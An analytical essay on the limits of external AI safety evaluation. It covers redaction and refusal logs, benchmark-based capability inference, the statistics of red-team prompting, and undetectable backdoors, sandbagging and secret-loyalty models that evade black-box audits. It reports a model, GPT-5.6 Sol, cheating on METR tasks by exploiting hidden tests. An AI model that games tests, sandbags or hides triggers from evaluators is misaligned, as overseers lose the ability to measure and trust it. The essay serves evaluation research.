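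Readers can even estimate how much the redacted evidence affected METR's conclusion. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The benchmark analysis that METR could publish gives a multiple of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The two central estimates are almost the same, so the redacted evidence as a whole did not move METR's estimate far from the published one.

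Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment differently. He takes METR to be implying that it published only the arguments it was free to make and that its full case is stronger. He may be right about METR's confidence, but his reading is doubtful as a claim about the size of the speed-up. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even if that evidence was the most informative available, it may not point to a larger speed-up.

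Readers can't use the comparison with the benchmark to check every conclusion. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but readers can't see its detailed estimates of AI's contribution. Mowshowitz also lists as a central conclusion that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. On these two questions, readers have to trust METR's judgment. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had objected to this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

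Anthropic also withheld some information from METR. It could decline individual requests, and Radar Digital reports that it denied some requests for data. According to Bot Mutiny, it also dropped a planned check, midway through, of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. That is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic could already have known what the check would show and dropped it for that reason. It could also have been protecting commercially sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power as an example of this. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The public does know that Anthropic dropped the check, whereas it would not know if a company had left the earlier exercise.

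### Terms to settle before the first question

The agreement should fix the grounds for refusal in advance and define them by the question, not the answer. For example, it could rule out questions about the suppliers of training data, because the evaluator can predict what that excludes. A ground such as "nothing commercially sensitive" would let a developer look at a result before deciding whether it is sensitive. Anthropic also withholds information that could be useful to malicious actors, and a developer often has to see an answer to judge whether it could be. In such cases the evaluator should see the material even if the public can't. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator with both versions can check whether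 the deletions match the stated grounds.

Somebody also has to log every refusal, with the question, the date, the reason given and the person who decided. One refusal rarely proves much, but a pattern of refusals can. Suppose a developer refuses 12 of an evaluator's 72 questions, and 9 of those refusals fall among the 12 questions about escapes. If the refusals were spread at random, a cluster that large would occur about once in two million audits. Chance is then not a plausible explanation, but there might be an innocent one, since transcripts of escapes probably contain more attack methods than other transcripts. With the log, the evaluator would know which refusals to challenge.

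The published report should give the number of refusals and redactions, broken down by subject. In the example, readers who saw only "12 of 72" would miss the concentration shown by "9 of 12 on escapes and 3 of 60 on everything else." METR has published some information of this kind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, counts five passages that METR had read but that the public version omits. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, who works at METR, listed what the redactions covered, including details of the assurance checklist. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Such descriptions are more useful than a count alone because they tell readers which conclusions they can check.

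A developer should not be able to withdraw silently once it has seen any results. A developer that withdraws before then can't be reacting to what the evaluator found, though it may already know the results of its own tests. If developers won't join on those terms, the evaluator could publish only the numbers, such as "five developers began and four finished". There are so few leading developers that even this might identify the one that left, but readers would at least know that the findings come from a selected group.

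A right to veto publication creates the same problem for an audit of one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. That statement is reassuring about their review, but readers can't tell from it whether a developer with the same right has ever blocked another one. An evaluator that accepts a veto should therefore insist on being free to announce when it is used.

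Evaluators may struggle to negotiate such terms contract by contract. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny. If a law or an industry standard required a public refusal log, evaluators would not have to negotiate for one with the companies they examine.

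## Estimating an untested capability from permitted tests

Some developers will refuse every question about a particular field. Suppose a developer releases exact scores for coding, mathematics and general knowledge, but nothing on attacks against industrial control systems. By the matrix test, the released scores do not constrain the missing score at all. The evaluator can still estimate it by assuming that it relates to the model's other scores as it does in other models. This assumption works fairly well for most models, but it can fail badly if the developer treated the field differently in training.

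### Why scores on different tests rise together

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks that they interpreted as general capability, captured nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together captured about 97%.

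Ruan and colleagues also checked whether such components could predict results on other tests. For two benchmarks of multi-step tasks for AI agents, they fitted a curve to all but the top tenth of the models. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's results, even though the models used to fit it had scored more than ten percentage points lower. An evaluator who knows a model's ordinary scores but not its agent scores could make the same kind of prediction.

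The research group Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model gets a single capability number C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score 73%. Software chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The formula then predicts a model's score on a benchmark it has never taken, if enough other models have taken that benchmark.

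Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between AI models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures describe scores used in the fit, so predictions for missing scores are probably less accurate.

They also converted the capability number, C, into METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Their formula, e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, gives about 3 hours for GPT-5, roughly a third more than METR measured, and 1 hour 48 minutes for o3, roughly a fifth more. Errors of that size are acceptable for a method that needs no new tests, although one or both models may have been used to fit the formula.

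Later work has found much the same general factor. *Messier* (2026) used a separate collection of results to rank 74 models and got nearly the same order as Epoch's index, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement). *Frontier Lag* (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 between the index and Chatbot Arena ratings for 53 models. This agreement is good evidence that the index measures something real, but much weaker evidence about a skill that none of the tests cover.

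The strength of the general factor also depends on which models and tests go into the table. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks created since 2023 and found that the first component captured about half of the variation. Epoch AI puts the median rank correlation between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, at 0.68. Squaring this gives 0.46, so a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in ranks on the other. Even this may overstate how well one benchmark predicts another, because a wide range of release dates raises the correlation. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, but an evaluator usually wants to compare a new model with others released around the same time.

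### A prediction and its margin of error

Suppose the evaluator has 100 control-system tasks and runs six older models on them, which doesn't require the developer's permission. A public index gives each model's general capability. All the figures are invented.

| Older model | General index | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 23 |
| B | 154 | 22 |
| C | 158 | 39 |
| D | 162 | 45 |
| E | 166 | 50 |
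| F | 170 | 61 |

The new model has an index of 172, and the developer won't let anyone test it on these tasks. The evaluator estimates its result in four steps:

1. **Fit a line.** The six models have an average index of 160 and solve an average of 40 tasks. The line with the smallest sum of squared errors passes through that average and rises by two tasks for each index point.
2. **Read off the prediction.** The new model is 12 points above the average, so the line predicts 40 + 2 × 12 = 64 tasks.
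3. **Measure how far the older models are from the line.** The differences are 3, −6, 3, 1, −2 and 1, and their squares add up to 60. Fitting the line used up two of the six data points, in effect, so the evaluator divides by four and takes the square root, which gives a typical error of 3.87 tasks.
4. **Calculate the prediction interval.** For 95% confidence, the margin is 2.78 × 3.87 × √(1 + 1/6 + 12²/280), or about 14 tasks.

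The factor 2.78 is large because there are only six older models. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new model's distance from the line, the 1/6 for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about the line's slope. In that last term, 12 is the new model's distance from the average index, and 280 is the sum of the six older models' squared distances from that average.

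The evaluator can therefore expect the new model to solve between 50 and 78 tasks. This is some evidence that the model is below the agreed danger level if that level is 80, but if it is 70, the model could be above or below it. A model with an index of 180 would have a wider interval, from 63 to 97, because the line is less reliable further from the data. A straight line would also eventually predict more than 100 solved tasks, which is why both research teams used S-shaped curves.

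The calculation treats the index as exact, but the index may be very uncertain for a model with few published scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated the capability of 782 models, and the largest standard error was about 25 times the median. More importantly, the interval covers only ordinary variation among models like the six, so a model with special training in control systems could fall far outside it.

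### Removing one field of knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed how much a model's performance in a single field can differ from its general scores. They trained some language models from scratch with documents on biology topics that could help someone make a weapon, and others without them. A strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the final stage. A milder version used a second program in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

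The models answered biology questions that are harmless themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. One test showed the model four possible answers together, while the other scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them. Random guessing would get 25% on either test. The general score is the average of four benchmarks on academic knowledge, common sense and reading.

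| Training data | Biology, answers together | Biology, answers separate | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Milder filter in the final stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The strict filter cut the second biology score to the level of guessing but lowered the general average by only half a point. With the milder filter, the general average rose while both biology scores fell. An evaluator who saw only the general scores would have expected the mildly filtered model to know slightly more biology than the unfiltered one.

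Conversely, including the documents that the strict filter removes raises the biology scores by about 8 and 12 points, while the general average barely changes. A developer could likewise give a model extra material on control systems without visibly changing its scores on the permitted tests.

These models had 6.9 billion parameters and were not competitive with the best models of their size, so the figures for a leading model might be quite different. It was also difficult to add the knowledge later by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. But the models could answer questions well when given a passage containing the answer. An evaluator who learns that a developer filtered a field out of the training data should therefore ask how the model performs with a search tool.

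### Adding a skill

Large developers also specialise, if less sharply. Epoch AI found a second, borderline-significant component in its benchmark data, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest on it. High-ranking models are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its general capability predicted. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index despite being very capable in its field.

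Targeted training can distort a narrow measure too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier set of tasks had only 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most, mainly cybersecurity and machine-learning problems. Solving one or two more of them would noticeably raise a model's time horizon, and a developer could train the model on similar problems to do so. Estimates of its ability at other kinds of work would then be too high if they were based on the time horizon.

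Whether an estimate extends to an untested skill depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to train each one because customers want them all.

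The difference matters especially for dangerous capabilities, because few ordinary customers want them. In a contingent world, a model with no training in control-system attacks would do worse at them than its index predicts, and one with special training would do better. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent view. Heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though such training could also improve other skills.

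Results from November 2026 also suggest that scores on tasks a computer can check may overstate how well a model does work that requires judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

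### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had to rely on an inference of this kind because its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol gave no clear result. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

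The estimated time horizon rose from 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, to more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success. The gap is so large because METR fits a curve to success rates at different task lengths and defines the time horizon as the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model honestly solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks, and cheats on another 20% of the eight-hour tasks. If cheating counts as failure, a curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 13 hours. If it counts as success, the eight-hour success rate rises to 80%, and the curve crosses 50% at about 280 hours. No task in the set is nearly that long, so the higher estimate depends entirely on extending the curve.

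Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so it turned to benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and to the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also believed that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

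The conclusion about software seems reasonable because a model far ahead of its competitors in general ability should stand out on many benchmarks, and METR didn't have to infer a rare skill from common ones. But METR's post doesn't list OpenAI's scores, so readers can't repeat the inference. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI counted cheating in its own tests, which an evaluator could find out by asking OpenAI. If OpenAI counted cheating as success, the scores overstate the model's honest performance and METR's conclusion is conservative, but if OpenAI counted it as failure, the scores may understate what the model can do.

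The trend is weaker evidence, because it describes what to expect of a typical new model and can't show whether a particular one is exceptional. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. In January 2026, the longest time horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At the long-run pace, the longest horizon would have reached about 6.5 hours when Opus 4.6 came out, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide to show whether the model was on the trend or far above it.

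OpenAI could also have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR has relied on similar evidence for Anthropic's models. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, which a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Scores that all reflect the same general factor largely repeat one another, and even 212 of them are weak evidence about a field that none of them cover.

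For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview and one of its own tasks, in which the model has to train a small language model efficiently. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators will probably have to rely on indirect evidence more often unless they can develop harder tests quickly enough.

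### When the estimate is good enough

Permitted tests can give a reasonable estimate of an untested capability when other models' results in that field closely follow their general scores and the new model is not far outside those models' range. The danger level should also lie well outside the estimate's prediction interval. The remaining assumptions are about the new model and its developer, and the evaluator can test most of them with extra questions.

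| Assumption | Question that would test it |
|---|---|
| The developer gave the field no special treatment | Which topics did you filter out, and for which did you add documents, practice tasks or expert help? |
| The developer did not select flattering or unremarkable scores | What did the model score on every benchmark in this list, which we fixed in advance? |
| The scores are comparable with those of other models | What tools and computing budget did the model have, and how did you count cheating? |
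| The general factor predicts this model's results | What did it score on this other specialised test, for which we have already recorded a prediction? |

A correct prediction on the other specialised test would make the estimate more credible, though the developer could still have specially trained the model in the untested field. A clear miss would show that the prediction interval is too narrow for this model. None of these checks rules out deliberate underperformance, which would lower the scores on the permitted tests and therefore the estimate.

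The best extra question asks for a single total from the untested field. In the control-system example, the developer could run the new model on 20 of the 100 tasks, chosen at random, and release only the number solved. The line predicts about 13. A model that could solve 78 of the 100 tasks, the top of the prediction interval, would solve 19 or 20 of the sample about 3% of the time, compared with about 74% for a specially trained model that could solve 95. The evaluator would have a good chance of catching the specially trained model without the developer having to disclose which tasks it solved or how.

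## Prompting the model and judging a clean record

A developer that won't release any scores from a field may still let the evaluator prompt the model. If one prompt brings out a dangerous ability, the evaluator knows the model has it. More often no prompt does, and the evaluator has to judge how strongly this clean record suggests that the model lacks the ability. That depends on how likely the prompts were to bring out the ability if the model had it, and on whether the model could have hidden it.

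### How many prompts it takes

Let ε be the share of prompts that contain the trigger. One prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, and m independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is close to e^(−mε) when ε is small. To bring the chance of missing it down to η, the evaluator needs about

m = ln(1/η) / ε

prompts. For a 95% chance of catching the trigger, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3. The evaluator therefore needs about 300 prompts for a trigger in one prompt out of 100, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. For a 99% chance, the second figure rises to about 46,000.

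In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often a model with a given rate of harmful responses would finish a test with a clean record. Kaur also reviewed eight public test sets, of which the largest has 2,100 prompts and the widely used AdvBench has 520.

| True rate of harmful responses | Clean record on 520 prompts | On 2,100 | On 10,000 | Prompts needed to catch it 95% of the time |
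|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who sees no harmful response in n prompts can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful responses is below about 3/n. For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. At that limit, a service that handles ten million similar prompts a day would produce 57,000 harmful responses daily. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Showing a rate that low with this formula would take about three billion prompts without a harmful response.

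Even when a test has a 95% chance of catching a trigger, the chance that a model that passes is safe also depends on how likely a trigger seemed beforehand. Suppose the evaluator initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had a trigger that one in 10,000 prompts would set off. After 1,000 clean prompts, that chance is still 9.1%. After 30,000, it is about 0.6%.

Kaur nevertheless objects to dismissing clean records, because they are strong evidence about common harms. A clean result on 520 prompts reduces the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of almost 14, but it reduces the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3.

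These figures assume that the model shows the behaviour whenever the trigger is present, and that the evaluator recognises it. If the model responds to the trigger 70% of the time and the grading program catches half of those responses, the effective rate is 35% of ε, and the number of prompts needed rises from 30,000 to about 86,000. Better grading is therefore as useful as more prompts. For example, an evaluator who counts failed escape attempts as well as successful ones is looking for a more frequent event.

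### Counting independent tests

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

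Repeated answers to the same prompt cause similar confusion. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that on 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users would care about the share of responses that are harmful, because responses are what they receive.

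An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has in Kaur's terms run one test. That test may still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. To find out, the evaluator has to measure how often the expert's method finds the dangerous ability in a positive control, a model known to have it. If the method succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of acceptable ones, a clean test reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about whether a harm rate is 0.1% or half that.

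A high success rate alone proves little. If the same method also raised an alarm on 85% of acceptable models, a campaign that raised no alarm would reduce the odds of a hidden capability by a factor of only 1.5. Developers often build suitable control models, but according to Kaur almost none report how often their methods succeed on them. Even a good control can mislead if the model under test recognises the evaluation and changes its behaviour but the control does not.

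### When the approved prompts leave out the trigger

If the approved prompts never contain the trigger, ε is zero, and the chance of a clean record is 100% however many prompts the evaluator sends. The developer can exclude a trigger without knowing about it. For example, a limit on length excludes a trigger that appears only late in a long task, and a ban on tools excludes one that depends on a working internet connection. Evaluators should ask about such limits as carefully as they ask about forbidden subjects.

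A clean test is therefore evidence about actual use only if the evaluator has reason to think the test prompts resemble the real ones. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. Benchmarks of harmful requests may be much closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

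Some researchers use test results to predict how a model will behave in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probabilities that test queries bring out a behaviour to predict how risks grow with the scale of deployment. This method can estimate rates too low to test directly, but it assumes that the test queries are representative, so a trigger absent from all of them would make the forecast wrong.

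Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how large the resulting errors must be. Let δ be the trigger's share of prompts in actual use, and L the extra harm from a triggered prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive evaluator draws m prompts at random from the test collection and estimates the model's average harm in use. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for either a safe model or a dangerous one is at least

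(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

The proof compares two models that answer identically unless the trigger is present. With probability (1 − ε)^m, the evaluator never encounters the trigger and sees the same answers from both. Their true risks differ by δL, so any single estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. The formula has a factor of 1/4 rather than 1/2 because the proof is not as tight as it could be.

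Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt out of 10,000 but in a fifth of real conversations, and the dangerous model does full harm (L = 1) every time it appears. That model's risk is then 20%, and the safe model's is zero. The minimum error is 4.5 percentage points after 1,000 test prompts and about 0.25 points after 30,000. If the approved prompts exclude the trigger, the minimum stays at 5 points however many are run.

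An adaptive evaluator chooses each prompt in light of the earlier answers. Srivastava's proof for this case prevents clever choices from helping by scattering the triggers among all possible prompts as if at random. Every new prompt then has the same chance, ε, of containing one, so m prompts find a trigger with probability at most mε. But random scattering makes triggers just as rare in actual use, so the risk at stake shrinks from δL to εL. The minimum error becomes

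(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

In the example, that is about 0.002 percentage points after 1,000 prompts, roughly 2,000 times less than for the passive evaluator. From 10,000 prompts on, the formula gives no minimum. The bound shows that skill doesn't help an evaluator find randomly scattered triggers, but it doesn't show that a skilled evaluator would miss a large risk. It therefore doesn't sufficiently support Srivastava's broad conclusion that no evaluator limited to prompts can reliably estimate the risk from such models when mε is small.

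Both proofs concern worst cases, and Srivastava acknowledges they don't show that ordinary training produces such models. They also assume that no prompt without the trigger would reveal the dangerous model. Many plausible triggers, such as a date, a company's name or a sign that the model has left the test environment, are meaningful rather than random, so an evaluator could guess them.

### Triggers that only a keyholder can find

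A trigger that is common in use can still be impossible to guess without a secret key. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that this is possible for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own data, but the company keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

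Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, that anyone can build such a backdoor into any classifier. People without the key may query both the clean version and the altered one, but they cannot find a single input on which the two differ with a realistic amount of computing. The researchers proved a stronger result for certain simple types of model, where even a person with the complete model and its training data could not tell whether it had a backdoor.

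Srivastava uses a similar argument to fill the gap left by the adaptive bound. If whoever deploys the model holds the key, every real prompt can contain a trigger, while an evaluator without the key has practically no chance of producing one.

These theorems show what a determined deceiver could do, not that any developer has done it. The one by Goldwasser and colleagues concerns classifiers, not language models that write text and use tools. Its practical lesson is that an evaluator who distrusts the developer can't rule out a planted trigger by prompting, and may do better to check how the developer trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss neutralising a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters inputs. A few more rounds of training may leave the backdoor intact.

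An attacker who can only corrupt training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a condition can't have this kind of protection if it reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. A training process that teaches the model to recognise the condition from labelled examples could teach a defender's model the same thing, using no more examples than the attacker did. But the defender needs examples already labelled as containing the trigger or not, and Kaneko also assumes it has full access to the model, whereas an evaluator who can only send prompts has neither.

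### A floor under a model's abilities, but no ceiling

A model may also recognise what the evaluator is testing and choose to do badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, stated that evaluations can therefore establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. The usual explanation is that the evaluator may not have tried hard enough to bring out the model's best performance. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a different reason, based on what the evaluator can perceive.

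Mahran describes both the evaluator and the model by the inputs that each can't tell apart. In one example, there are twenty worked solutions to a problem. Their final answers run from 0 to 9, and each answer appears once with valid reasoning and once with flawed reasoning. The evaluator reads only the final answers. It sends the model each solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to it, which Mahran calls an echo test. Three models take the test:

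- The first misreads every 8 as a 3. It has to give the same reply to both, so it fails on at least one of them.
- The second reads the final answers correctly but can't follow the reasoning. It passes by always sending back a valid solution with the right final answer.
- The third can also judge the reasoning. It passes too, and it can do so with exactly the same replies as the second model.

A pass proves that a model can tell the ten answers apart, but doesn't show whether it can tell good reasoning from bad. Mahran proves that this holds generally. A model that can't make a distinction the evaluator can make will fail somewhere, but a model that can make further distinctions can act as if it couldn't. The evaluator therefore learns the minimum that the model can distinguish but not the maximum, and no other test the evaluator can grade would reveal more about that maximum.

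With a second evaluator reading the reasoning, the third model could show what it can do if it were willing. But if it keeps sending back valid solutions, it will now fail on every flawed one, just as the second model does. An evaluator who treated each failure as a sign of hiding would have accused the first model earlier and would now accuse both the honest second model and the third.

More generally, even if a model can make every distinction a weaker model can, it may still give exactly the weaker model's answers. An evaluator who sees only the answers could not then tell the two models apart, no matter how many prompts the evaluator sent. This is close to a truism, but it shows that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the model cooperated.

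Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that its model could not scheme against its developers, relied partly on tests of whether the model understood its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that even a little strategic awareness would give a model both a reason to fail those tests on purpose and the ability to do so. The safety case therefore assumed the inability it was meant to demonstrate. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that if a model reacts to signs of evaluation, the results of a finite set of tests may fit several explanations of its behaviour.

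Mahran's results depend on several conditions:

- **The model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next.** The proofs also treat its replies as fixed. If they vary at random, a model that confuses two inputs may pass on both by luck, with a probability of at most one in four. Testing each input five times reduces that to less than 0.1%.
- **The evaluator tries every case.** Nobody can do this with a language model, so a real pass gives a less certain minimum than the theorem does.
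- **The model knows whom to imitate and how.** The theorem shows that suitable replies exist, but a given model may not be able to work them out.
- **The results concern telling things apart, not skill.** A program that merely copies its input passes the echo test without understanding anything.

The third condition gives evaluators some hope, because real imitation is often imperfect. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters that was instructed to do badly on multiple-choice questions. Its answers clustered in certain positions on the list, and a measure of how evenly they were spread fell from 0.972 to 0.681. The pattern persisted when the researchers reordered the options. But they found it in only one model with one instruction, and they warned that a more sophisticated model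 would not show it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), models that imitated weaker ones evaded black-box detection.

Even a flawed imitation of a weak model doesn't prove that a model is hiding capabilities, because the result may look like some other honest model. The evaluator needs to know how honest weak models behave before calling a pattern suspicious. For example, they usually do better on easy questions than on hard ones, so the opposite pattern needs an explanation.

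An evaluator may learn more by requesting evidence that the model doesn't control, such as network logs, than by requesting another thousand prompts. If a model reports that it failed to escape from a test environment, but a log that it can't alter shows an outside connection, the model can't have reported honestly. Mahran proves that a model controlling one source of evidence can hide only what all the other sources miss, if the evaluator checks the sources against one another. A written explanation from the model adds little, because the model controls that too.

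### What the evaluator knows beforehand

An evaluator who knows something about the trigger can raise ε by choosing prompts that are more likely to contain it. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 prompts in a collection, but only in prompts on a subject that makes up 1% of the collection. It then appears in one of every 100 prompts on that subject, so 300 of those prompts have about the same chance of including the trigger as 30,000 drawn from the whole collection.

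Lamerton and Roger tested how much such knowledge helps in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They studied three language models with a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. The models encouraged extreme, harmful actions when the user was already inclined toward such actions and wanted to help this politician. With other users, or when another politician stood to benefit, the models almost always behaved normally. When both conditions were met, the loyalty showed about 70% of the time.

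The researchers tried five fixed techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalty or writing the beginning of its reply. Each technique used ten prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times. The researchers varied how much the person writing the prompts knew:

| Level | What the evaluator knew | Highest detection rate for any technique on the three models |
|---|---|---|
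| 1 | That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Also that a model can be secretly loyal to somebody | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the conditions that bring out the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's identity | 17% |

Each combination of technique, model and level had 30 answers, so the individual figures are uncertain. By the calculation used for clean records, 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9.5%. The best result, 5 out of 30, is compatible with a rate of about 7% to 34%. The overall pattern is clearer. Across the three models, the techniques found nothing in 1,350 answers at the first three levels and succeeded in 21 of 450 at the fourth.

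Knowing the conditions didn't help at all, but the fixed techniques were mainly attempts to get the model to reveal its loyalty. They did not act out a conversation in which the loyalty would show. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on questions about hidden objectives, and weaker evidence against prompting in general. By contrast, an evaluator who happened to hold two conversations that met both conditions would have about a 91% chance of seeing the behaviour.

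Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated tool that holds whole conversations with a model. At the first three levels, Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from untrained versions. When they gave it both the politician's name and the conditions, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of the 20 conversations with each model. But the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of its conversations, so a positive result at this level means little unless it is compared with results from the untrained model.

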